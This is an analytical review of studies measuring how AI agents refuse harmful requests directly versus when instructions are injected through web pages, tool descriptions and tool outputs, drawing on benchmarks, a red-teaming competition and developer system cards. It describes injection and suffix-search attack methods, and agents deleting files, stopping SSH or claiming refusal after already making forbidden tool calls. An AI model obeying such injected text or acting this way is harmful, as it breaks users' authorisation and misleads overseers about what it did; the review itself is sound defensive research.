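They always computed r without the request being scored. If the score carries information, a harmful request should usually score higher than a harmless one, which would happen in half of random pairs by chance. With the direction derived from chat, the harmful request scored higher in 81% of pairs of tool-action requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-12B, compared with 95% and 91% in chat itself. The signal was a little weaker with tools but stayed well above chance, ranging from 76% to 91% across all eight models.

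Next they measured how often each model refused at each level of the harm reading, separately for chat and tool use, and found the reading at which it refused half the time. This refusal threshold was higher with tools in all eight models. In chat, five of the eight models were more likely than not to refuse even harmful requests with the lowest readings. With tools, models often complied at the same readings. For the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

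Requests with equal harm readings were refused at different rates in the two conditions, so tool prompts cannot be affecting refusal only by lowering the readings while the threshold stays the same. The readings did fall for 81% to 100% of requests in the seven models with a conventional architecture. But when Rodríguez and colleagues measured the shift along 400 random directions, the shift along the harm direction was unexceptional by comparison, so it looks like a general effect of a different prompt.

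This is convincing as a description of behaviour but less so as an account of the mechanism, because researchers can often extract information from a model that the model doesn't use. To test causation, Rodríguez and colleagues suppressed the neurons that contribute most to the harm reading in one condition. In all seven conventional models, this weakened the reading in that condition more than suppressing the neurons that contribute most in the other condition. However, they measured the harm reading, not refusal, and a similar experiment on attention heads, another component of the model, gave no consistent result.

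Refusals also seem easier to overturn when the model has tools. For requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, an automated search looked for meaningless text that would overturn the refusal when added to the end of the request. Within 40 rounds, it succeeded on 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with tools and 20% of Gemma-4-12B's, but on none of either model's chat refusals. These figures come from only 8 to 12 requests per model, and the search needs access to the model's internals, which someone leaving a comment on a forum rarely has.

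Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, but many current agents reason at length before acting. They also could not say which stage of training produces the higher threshold. Kumar and colleagues had guessed that refusal training contains too few examples of agents at work, which fits these results but remains unconfirmed.

### Refusing in words while making the call

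People often cite two other 2026 papers alongside this work as evidence of the same gap. Both are useful, but neither cleanly compares chat with tool use.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for handling sensitive records in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In some runs, the model refused the request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call. When the system message encouraged tool use, this happened in 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals and 7.2% of Claude's.

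The models had tools in every run, so there is no chat-only condition for comparison, and only two of the seven scenarios in each field were plain requests without a jailbreak. Some of the contradictions may be fairly innocent, since a model that opened a patient file, saw what was in it and declined to pass it on would count as one. The study does establish that a grader who reads only the last message can record a refusal when the model has already carried out the operation.

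In the same experiment, Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences to the developer's system message telling the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool. The share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. The direct refusal rate therefore depends on the system message as well as the model, so a paired test has to use the same message for direct and injected requests.

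Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told two open-weight models never to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to get around the limit, then sent them ordinary requests that called for larger transfers. When it had a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rule or tried to in 63% of the simplest cases and in 85% of cases that described the payment as an internal adjustment. Without the tool, it never recommended breaking the rule.

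The study's abstract says both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases. In the emergency scenarios, its violation rate was 18% both with and without the tool. The comparison is also uneven, because a model with a transfer tool can send the money, while a model without one can only give bad advice. Since the requests were harmless apart from exceeding the limit, the study tests whether models respect a restriction more than whether they refuse harm.

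Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over to agents, but their survey adds little independent support because it relies partly on BrowserART and the component tests.

### How much is left for injection to explain

A common way to show the danger of injection is to point out that a model refuses something in chat and then does it when a web page says so. That comparison changes two things at once, the model's tool access and the source of the instruction. If R stands for a refusal rate on the same set of operations, the total drop splits into two parts:

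R(chat) − R(injected) = [R(chat) − R(direct, with tools)] + [R(direct, with tools) − R(injected)].

Only the second bracket depends on injection. For Llama-3.1-8B in the tool-action condition, the first bracket is about 84 points, so injection could account for at most 9.6 more, even if the model obeyed every injected instruction it read. For Gemma-4-12B, the first bracket is 15.5 points, so injection could account for up to 78 more.

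The same limit applies to D, the set of operations that an agent refuses when the user asks directly. Based on the single terminal run of each CUAHarm task, D contains 29 of the 52 tasks for GPT-5, 5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a planted comment got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out all 52 tasks, only one of those successes would show that injection had bypassed a refusal.

Some of the harmful compliance that people blame on injection therefore also occurs when users ask directly, and for the most compliant agents nearly all of it does. Injection can have a large effect of its own only on agents that still refuse most direct requests when they have tools. Measuring that effect requires giving the same agent both direct and injected requests, as the benchmarks OS-Harm and RiOSWorld do.

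## Agents tested with both direct and injected requests

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a desktop agent the same deletion, program or settings change both as a user request and as an injected one. Among the main desktop benchmarks, CUAHarm has only direct requests, and VPI-Bench and RTC-Bench have only injected ones. The benchmark in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which adds phishing-style emails to the usual planted text, also covers only injection.

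*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) has the closest design, though it doesn't test desktop agents. It takes harmful actions from a single dataset and gives them to teams of cooperating agents, either by adding the action to the user's message or by corrupting a tool's output. Both attacks worked less well than placing a hostile agent in the team. The user-message attack isn't a direct request in the sense used here, because it tells the agents to drop their task and perform the harmful action instead. An agent that declines may be reacting to that crude override, which an honest user would never write, rather than to the harm.

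The remaining evidence comes from tests that put both kinds of request to the same agents but change the task as well.

### Risky users and risky screens

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 492 risky tasks in a virtual machine. In 238 tasks, the risk comes from the user, who might ask for pirated software or a dangerous system command. In the other 254, it comes from the environment, for example a phishing site, a pop-up or misleading text on the screen.

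They used a script to check whether the risky outcome had occurred in each run (completion), and GPT-4o to judge from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent had meant to bring it about (intention). On average, the agents completed 59.07% of the user-originated risks and 60.29% of the environmental ones. Intention was somewhat higher for environmental risks, at 89.12% against 81.33% for user-originated ones.

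The overall completion rates are nearly equal, but individual agents differed widely. When the published category figures are weighted by the number of tasks in each category, six of the ten agents completed a larger share of the tasks whose risk came from the user than of those whose risk came from the environment. GPT-4o completed roughly 78% of the user-risk tasks and 62% of the environmental ones, while Qwen2.5-VL completed roughly 39% and 54%.

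Most of the environmental tasks contain no injected instruction. Agents often tried to close a pop-up, missed the small button and clicked the advertisement, which counts as a completed risk. Others solved a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) without asking the user first. The category closest to injection is "induced text", with 50 tasks in which words on the screen prompt the agent to do something unsafe. Among the risky user requests, the category closest to deletions and settings changes is "OS operation", with 30 tasks.

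| Model | Induced text: intended | Induced text: completed | OS operation: intended | OS operation: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 77.1% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
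| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 66.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.1% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

Direct requests succeeded more often than on-screen text for four agents: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Qwen models. The difference was about 5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equivalent to less than two of the 30 OS tasks, and about 18 for Qwen2.5-VL. On-screen text succeeded more often for the other six agents, by up to 27 points.

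These agents did most of what the user asked, even when it was harmful, so there were few refusals for an injection to bypass. GPT-4.1 completed all but two of the 30 OS tasks, and those two failures may not have been refusals.

The Qwen models completed more induced-text risks than they were judged to intend, so the intention score is not strictly an attempt rate. A script measured completion and a language model judged intention, so the two measures can disagree. Yang and colleagues also found agents that caused harm without intending to.

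The distinction between user and environment risks is also unclear. Yang and colleagues count "file I/O" as a user-originated risk, yet they describe the danger as erroneous or malicious instructions inside files, which sounds a lot like injection. On average, the agents completed 33.3% of the file risks and 88.9% of the induced-text risks. These two categories differ by 56 points even though the trouble in both comes from text the agent reads, while user and environment risks as a whole differ by about one point. In this benchmark, the content of the task seems to matter far more than the source of the risk.

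The researchers ran candidate tasks repeatedly and mostly kept those that often triggered the risk, so none of these figures is an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. If that filter removed more tasks from one half than from the other, it also distorted the comparison.

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, likewise has separate tasks for deliberate misuse by the user and for injection. The agents they tested complied with many of the misuse requests and were also fairly vulnerable to injection. A language model judges whether each run was safe, but Liao and colleagues object that injected text can mislead the judge as well as the agent. RTC-Bench therefore uses scripts to check for completed attacks. If the objection is right, OS-Harm's judging errors would fall mainly on the injection tasks, which would make a comparison of the two sets less reliable.

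### Attackers who could choose their route

The largest published difference between direct and indirect attacks comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces. They could attack directly, by typing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting instructions in data the agent would read, such as a log entry.

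| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| An objective that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Overall, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. They did better in every category where people tried both kinds of attack, so the mix of categories can't explain the difference. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often, and narrowest for prohibited content, where they succeeded a little over three times as often.

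This difference fits the distinction between operations that are harmful in themselves, such as writing scams or malicious code, and operations that only lack permission, which include many of the prohibited actions. An agent that decides whether to refuse by judging a request's content would do worse on the prohibited actions, as these agents did. But the competition wasn't designed to test this explanation, and the rates could differ for other reasons.

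Chief among them is that the attackers chose their own route. Suppose that one scenario is easy and attacks on it succeed 40% of the time by either route, while another is hard and they succeed 4% of the time by either route. Each gets the same number of sessions. If attackers use injection in nine out of ten sessions on the easy scenario and in one out of ten on the hard one, the rates come out as

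indirect: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 4% = 36.4%

direct: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

In this example, it made no difference whether the request was direct or injected, yet the result looks much like the row for prohibited actions. Something like this could easily have happened, because some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, so a competitor who found an easy attack had good reason to keep using it.

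The direct attacks also went beyond plain requests, because competitors could disguise what they wanted, argue with the agent over several turns and revise attacks that failed. In one scenario, the agent is a shopping assistant that knows its user is 14, and the attacker has to persuade it to buy a gun. A 14-year-old who simply asked would presumably succeed less often than these experts did, so the direct column doesn't measure how often agents refuse openly harmful requests.

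The table counts sessions, and a competitor could try several times in each one. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%.

Finally, the tools were simulated, so the agents didn't have to find their way around a screen. A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), included computer-use agents in 8 of its 41 scenarios, but all its attacks were indirect. I think the 2025 figures are good evidence that skilled attackers had more success with injection, but we don't know how much of the difference is due to the route alone.

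### Which agents recognised the injection

RTC-Bench's start-to-finish runs show in the most detail what desktop agents do with an injected instruction, though the benchmark has no direct requests. The table compares the outcomes that Liao and colleagues recorded for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with those for three earlier Claude models.

| Agent | Completed the harmful operation | Tried and failed | Recognised the injection | Ignored it | Never reached it | Stopped suddenly | Cases |
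|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

(The published outcomes for Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47.)

The attack success rate rose from 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% for Opus 4.5, mostly because Opus 4.5 was better at using a computer. Once they found the injected text, the two models were about equally likely to start the harmful operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the text in 15 cases, and in the 35 where it did, it started the operation 32 times (91%). Opus 4.5 found the text in 44 cases and started the operation 39 times (89%).

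Opus 4.6 is the first of the five for which willingness clearly fell. It reached the text in all 50 cases, recognised it as an injection in 25 and carried out the harmful operation in the other 25. It completed every attack it failed to recognise, even though the operations included stopping SSH and deleting a system security folder. A general reluctance to damage the machine should have shown up in some of those 25 cases, but I see no sign of it.

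The 50 cases were the attacks that had succeeded most often in the full benchmark of 864. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the page with the injection, it fell for all 50, but for only 42.9% of the full set. The rates of 83% and 50% are therefore a poor estimate of how often the two Opus models would fail on a typical attack. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because they faced nearly the same cases.

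In the full set, success also depended on the kind of operation. The 24 harmful goals cover stealing data, tampering with files, and making the machine or its services unavailable. No agent succeeded in stealing data through the forum or the file-sharing site, though GPT-4o tried in 88% of cases on the forum and 73% on the file-sharing site. Deleting a folder takes one command, but stealing data requires finding a file, copying its contents and sending them somewhere, and the older agents usually failed before finishing.

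Attacks succeeded most often on RocketChat, a workplace chat program. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a message from a colleague more than a stranger's comment, and that sending a file is a natural thing to do in a chat. The benchmark can't separate these two explanations. Attacks succeeded less often when the user gave detailed instructions for the task, presumably because a vague request leaves the agent to take its instructions from the page.

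### Operator's checks and other defences

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the model refuses high-risk tasks, asks for confirmation before critical actions, and is actively monitored. For a later version built on its o3 model, OpenAI added training examples meant to teach the agent when to confirm and when to refuse. That version has no direct access to a terminal, which removes the most direct way to perform many of the operations in RTC-Bench.

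Liao and colleagues tested the original Operator as if an attentive user were supervising it. They counted an attack as blocked if the safety check detected an injection or if Operator asked for approval while carrying out the harmful operation. An attack could still count as a success if Operator asked only about a step of the legitimate task. On the full benchmark, attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases with these checks and in 30.9% when the user approved everything.

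In the start-to-finish runs, checks stopped 33 cases, 30 through the injection detector and 3 through requests for permission. This probably understates how many cases permission requests could stop alone, since some of the 30 might have led to a request if the detector hadn't come first.

Confirmation prompts are especially useful against injected instructions because the user, who did not authorize those instructions, can reject them. They are useless against a user who wants to do harm, since that user will approve the operation. An agent can therefore look very safe under injection and quite unsafe under misuse even if the model judges both requests the same way. Comparing the two results requires knowing whether confirmation prompts were on.

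Liao and colleagues also tried four added defences on the 50 selected cases. Two, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, are meant to catch injections before they affect the agent. The best version detected only 30%. Meta SecAlign, the defended version of Llama, followed the injected instruction in about half the tasks.

The fourth defence was a system message of a few sentences telling the agent to look out for injections and keep to the user's request. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Operator without checks still succeeded nearly 50% of the time, which Liao and colleagues rightly call insufficient. But without the message, attacks on the same cases had succeeded 100% and 94% of the time, respectively, when the agents started from the injected page. If the defence runs also started there, as most runs in the study did, the message prevented about half the attacks.

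### What the developers report

Anthropic tests its models on both harmful user requests and prompt injections, but with different tasks. Without added safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 88.39% of malicious computer-use requests and Opus 4.6 refused 88.34%, according to Anthropic results listed by HackerNoon.

The two models refused harmful requests from users about equally often, but on RTC-Bench Opus 4.6 recognised 25 injections and the other model recognised 3. I find this the most informative comparison available, because the models share a developer and were given the same tests. It suggests that recognising an injection and refusing a harmful request are separate skills.

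It doesn't show how many of an agent's direct refusals carry over. For that, the requests would have to cover the same operations. If they did, even the overall rates would go a long way. Let d be the share of operations that an agent refuses when the user asks, and j the share it declines when somebody injects them. The carry-over share, |D ∩ J| / |D|, must then lie between

max(0, d + j − 1) / d and min(d, j) / d.

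If an agent refused 88% of direct requests and 50% of the same requests when injected, it would refuse between 43% and 57% of the directly refused requests when they were injected. Opus 4.6 has roughly these refusal rates, but they come from different tasks, so this range can't be inferred from them. A developer could calculate such a range by using the same set of operations in both tests.

For newer models, the pairs in Anthropic's own reports look like this.

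| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Malicious computer-use requests refused | 88.34% | 85.71% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Injection success per attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% (first attempt) | 0.07% (Fable 5.1) |
| Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% | 2 of 14 |
| Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | 2 of 14 |

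The Opus 4.6 injection figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from the company's system card. They would correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios if that test also had 14. The safeguards in the September test were probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

Refusals of direct requests changed little between February and September, and may have fallen slightly. Successful injections fell from more than half the scenarios to two. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a different attacker is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

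Harmful users now appear to get further with these models than injections do if injections are counted by attempt, but not if they are counted by scenario. Mythos 5.1 did not refuse 14.3% of the malicious requests, while only 0.07% of injection attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. However, injections succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, which is also 14.3%, though the match is a coincidence. The rate per attempt applies to a single attempt, while the rate per scenario is more relevant to a persistent attacker. Mythos 5.1 also may not have completed every request it did not refuse.

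The two tests also used unequal attacks. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, generated the injections, and Anthropic allowed it to optimise them directly on the test cases, whereas the refusal figure comes from a fixed set of 112 requests. Success rates can depend heavily on the attacker. In a coding test, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5, and a stronger version succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. A low injection rate, including the 0.07% figure, may therefore partly reflect a weak attacker.

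Requests to Fable 5.1 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a classifier detects risky cybersecurity content. This happened to 10% of requests in the computer-use test and accounted for one of the two successful attacks. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes came through the older model. Anthropic also reports that the fallback models answer some direct requests that Mythos 5.1 alone would have refused. A safeguard against misuse can therefore make a product easier to inject and, occasionally, more likely to help a harmful user.

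In other Claude models, too, refusing direct harmful requests doesn't reliably go with resisting injected ones. Mythos 5.1 cooperates with human misuse more readily than Opus 5 and more readily accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify. Anthropic's computer-use injection figures are for Fable 5.1, the version of the same model that hands some requests to older models. With extended reasoning, attacks succeeded in 0.07% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.18% on Opus 5, rates too close to tell apart. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, shows the contrast more clearly. Tested as an agent without production safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison, but it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reports. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious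 instructions, so its injection scores don't show general resistance to them.

Refusal of direct harmful requests and resistance to injected ones can improve together, although an agent's score on one can't be inferred from its score on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in agent safety generally, and Anthropic singles out resistance to injection as the larger gain.

OpenAI's reports provide less basis for comparison. The system card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on disallowed content, on asking users for confirmation during computer use, and on prompt injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. This is consistent with the results of the 2025 competition. But a direct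 prompt injection is an attempt to override the model's instructions, which is different from openly asking for a harmful operation.

VentureBeat found that the card for the earlier GPT-5.2 gave injection scores without separating computer use from other kinds of agent. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack rates. The side-by-side figures for computer use therefore come almost entirely from one company's models.

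## The same text sent through different channels

In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, tested attacks on eight combinations of agent software and model in simulated copies of Gmail, PayPal, Windows and other systems. On the Windows tasks, direct attacks instead succeeded roughly two to seven times as often as indirect ones against all eight combinations. For example, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 21.7% of direct attacks and 7.7% of indirect ones.

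Neither result isolates the effect of the channel, because the attackers wrote different text for each channel. Chen and colleagues had an automated attacker revise each attack for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, and their direct attacks could also include planted text. When they gave agents the harmful goals as plain requests, almost all refused, so the 21.7% mostly reflects how well the attacker disguised those goals. *ClawSafety* (2026) has the same limitation, since its attacks through emails, web pages and skill files (stored instructions for an agent) were refined separately to look natural in each place.

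Benchmarks without an adaptive attacker can have the problem too. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. On average, the models followed the system message in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with the user's request, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of cases where it conflicted with text from a tool. However, the two sets of cases partly test different things, since only the first includes rules about permitted topics and only the second includes attempts to stop the model from finishing its task.

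Let S(t, c) be the success rate of text t sent through channel c. Comparing text A on a web page with text B in a user's message gives

S(A, page) − S(B, user) = [S(A, page) − S(A, user)] + [S(A, user) − S(B, user)].

The first bracket is the effect of the channel, and the second is the difference between the texts. Separating them requires sending text A through the user's message as well.

### Moving one payload between channels

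*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) compares two versions of each of 98 cases. Both versions of a case contain the same payload, a malicious instruction with a made-up reason for following it. The payload is in the user's message in one version and in text that belongs to a tool in the other.

In 50 cases, that text is a tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. The attack can succeed without the model running that tool, as long as reading the description leads it to misuse another, legitimate tool, for instance by emailing the wrong person. In 24 cases, the payload is in a tool's output, such as the body of an email the agent has fetched. These cases are the most similar to the forum comment about SSH. In the remaining 24, the description of one tool gives a rule for using another, such as sending a copy of every saved file to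 an outside server.

The ten models are all open-weight and range from 21 billion to 671 billion parameters. Syed and Yasaei called five of them "agent-native" because their developers present tool use as a main aim of training, and called the other five general-purpose. Syed and Yasaei ran each case three times with no system message and allowed up to five rounds of calls to simulated tools.

When the model had tools, a program checked whether it had called a legitimate tool with the attacker's details. Without tools there was no call to check, so a separate language model judged from the reply whether the model had complied with the payload. On 48 replies that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, this judge missed 6 of the 26 successful attacks and flagged no failed attacks as successful. The success rates for plain chat are therefore probably a little low.

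The main measure is the Safety Asymmetry Score, or SAS:

SAS = success rate through the tool − success rate in chat.

A positive score means that the model follows the payload more often when it comes from a tool. But the two conditions also differ in whether the model has tools at all, and models refuse less when they do, as Rodríguez and colleagues found. (*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a smaller average effect, 5.7 points, for models that also read images.) Syed and Yasaei therefore added a third condition, in which the payload stays in the user's message but the model has the same tools and the same program scores the result. The controlled score is

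SAS-trust = success rate through the tool − success rate in chat with the same tools.

| Model | Through the tool | Chat | Chat with tools | SAS | SAS-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3% | 12.2% | 36.7% | +35.0 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 55.1% | 79.3% | −15.0 | −39.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5% | 16.0% | 83.7% | +25.5 | −42.2 |

For GPT-OSS 120B, the first formula gives 47.3 − 12.2, or about 35 points, and the second gives 47.3 − 36.7, or about 10. (The published scores use unrounded rates.) So about 25 of the 35 points came from giving the model tools or from the accompanying change in scoring, not from where the payload was.

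Llama 3.3 70B followed the payload more often in chat than through the tool, by 55.1 − 40.1 = 15 points. The difference grows to about 39 points when the model has the same tools in both conditions. For Qwen3 Next 80B, the difference changes sign. Its SAS suggests that it follows the payload more often from a tool than from the user, but with tools available in both conditions, it followed the user's version twice as often as the tool's.

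### Most models followed the user more

Seven of the ten controlled scores are clearly negative, between −26.5 and −48.0, whereas most would be positive if agents tended to refuse their users and obey injected text. GLM 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B are within two points of zero, and only GPT-OSS 120B has a published confidence interval entirely above zero.

That interval, 3 to 18 points, is probably too narrow. It matches an interval calculated as if all 294 runs were independent, but they are three repeats of 98 cases, at a setting that removes most of the randomness between repeats. An interval that corrected for this might well include zero. The evidence for this model is stronger on the tool-description cases alone. It followed 64.0% of those payloads when they came from the tool and 38.7% when they came from the user, a difference large enough that the interval would still exclude zero after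 the correction.

The agent-native models average −11.6 and the general-purpose ones −35.8. Syed and Yasaei make this difference their headline result, but I would put less weight on it. Two of the five agent-native models, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 Next 80B, score like the general-purpose group. In a simple test that counts each model once, the difference is right at the edge of statistical significance. Their regression on individual runs gives much stronger evidence for it, but ten models are still few to generalise from.

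In a control condition with the tools available but no payload anywhere, the models never made the malicious call, which rules out the explanation that they were simply calling any tool they had.

In another control, Syed and Yasaei moved the payload into the system message. The agent-native models then followed it 49.7% of the time and the general-purpose models 56.5%, compared with about 41% for both groups when it came through the tool. The researchers interpret this as the expected ranking, with the system message above tools. But when the payload was in the user's message and the models had tools, the rates were even higher, at 52.5% for the agent-native models and 77.7% for the general-purpose ones. Developers usually intend the system message to outrank the user.

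A negative controlled score is mostly good, since it means the model distinguishes its user from a tool. But it is a poor measure of how safe the model is, because a model that obeyed everyone would score zero, and so would one that obeyed nobody. Llama 3.3 70B has one of the most negative scores and still followed 40.1% of the payloads that came through tools.

### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

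The largest difference in the study is between payloads in tool descriptions and payloads in tool outputs. Agent-native models followed 53.3% of those in descriptions and 6.7% of those in outputs, while general-purpose models followed 46.1% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models, all but Gemma 3 27B, followed payloads in descriptions more often. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. They consider this comparison their cleanest evidence because the tools and scoring are the same for both channels.

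The 50 description cases and the 24 output cases, however, use different tasks and different instructions, so this comparison has the same flaw as the unpaired benchmarks. The published counts allow a rough correction, because each set also has a version that puts the payload in the user's message and gives the model the same tools.

| Models and cases | Through the tool | Chat with tools | Difference in points | Ratio |
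|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native, descriptions | 53.3% | 60.4% | −7.1 | 0.88 |
| Agent-native, outputs | 6.7% | 26.1% | −19.4 | 0.26 |
| General-purpose, descriptions | 46.1% | 90.1% | −44.0 | 0.51 |
| General-purpose, outputs | 16.7% | 43.3% | −26.7 | 0.38 |

Models followed the output payloads less than half as often as the description payloads even when both were placed in the user's message. For agent-native models, the finding still holds after correcting for this difference. Moving a payload out of the user's message reduced its success rate by about an eighth when it went into a description and by three quarters when it went into an output. For general-purpose models, the answer depends on the measure, because success rates fell by more percentage points for descriptions but by a larger proportion for outputs.

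This correction may discount the original claim too much. In the chat version of an output case, the user pastes in an email and asks for a summary, so the payload is still a stranger's text that the user is quoting. Models may have followed it less often because they treated it as quoted text rather than as the user's own request. If so, the baseline is too low, and the drop from a user's own request to a tool output is larger than the table shows.

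*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates Syed and Yasaei's result in a browser. WebMCP is a draft standard that would let web pages offer tools to visiting agents. The researchers acted as a hostile advertising script on the page. Without defences, their attacks succeeded in 69 of 80 runs when the instruction was in a tool's description and 42 of 80 (53%) when it was in a tool's output. Attacks through descriptions succeeded more often, as in Syed and Yasaei's study, but the rate for outputs was far higher than in that study. The test used a single language model, and the output attack needed an extra step because the agent had to call one tool before it could read the instruction to use another.

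Today the user or developer normally chooses an agent's tools, so a stranger who can comment on a forum usually can't write a tool description. If web pages can supply tools, as with WebMCP, strangers can use the channel whose instructions models seem more likely to follow.

One possible reason for that trust is where the chat format places tool descriptions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that the Qwen and GPT-OSS formats put them inside the system or developer message. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to rank that message above the user's, which could explain why GPT-OSS 120B followed descriptions more than its user. But GPT-OSS 20B, from the same family, scored only +2.7 on the description cases, so this can't be the whole explanation.

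Other work on tool descriptions reports results that seem to conflict. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models followed malicious tool descriptions in over 89% of cases, but *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that attacks designed for tool outputs lose most of their effectiveness when moved into a description. These findings can both be true if an attack's wording has to suit the channel. A rule about how to use a tool looks normal in a manual but odd in an email, while the reverse is true of a note from a colleague. Identical text can therefore be more plausible in one channel than in another, and matching the text more carefully can't fix this.

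### How much this says about refusal

Many of the payloads are instructions for permission-dependent operations, such as changing the address on an email or copying files to another server, which a model can reasonably carry out for its user. When the description payloads came from the user, general-purpose models followed 90.1% of them, so they refused at most about one in ten.

The study therefore tests whether a user's words carry more weight than a tool's. It provides much less evidence on whether a refusal of a direct request survives injection, because its main scores count successes. Across the three conditions in the table of scores, the model refused in 18.6% of runs and ignored the payload in 30.1%. Syed and Yasaei are releasing their individual runs, though, so others could calculate the carry-over share, |D ∩ J| / |D|, for these operations.

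The two versions also match slightly less closely than the description of the method suggests. Syed and Yasaei state that a program enforced identical malicious text in both. But in the tool-description example they print, the tool version gives a standing rule for sending email, while the chat version uses the same address and excuse to politely ask for a change to one email. An agent may well accept a polite request about a single message more readily than a standing rule.

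None of the models in this study worked from a screen, and no published test appears to repeat the matched-payload design on an agent that does. The chat format in the study labels text from a tool as tool output. A screenshot doesn't label a stranger's comment this way, so the low rate for tool outputs may not carry over to computer-use agents. The models are also older open-weight ones, and the attacks were short, fixed and in English.

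The absolute rates depend heavily on how the cases were written. Syed and Yasaei also ran their models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built on the descriptions of real tools. Attack success rates ranged from 1.8% to 20.8%, compared with 16% to 73% on their own description cases. The two sets ranked the models in a moderately similar order (correlation 0.62, confidence interval 0.05 to 0.87). MCPTox attacks only through descriptions, so this result supports the ranking of models but not the comparison between channels.

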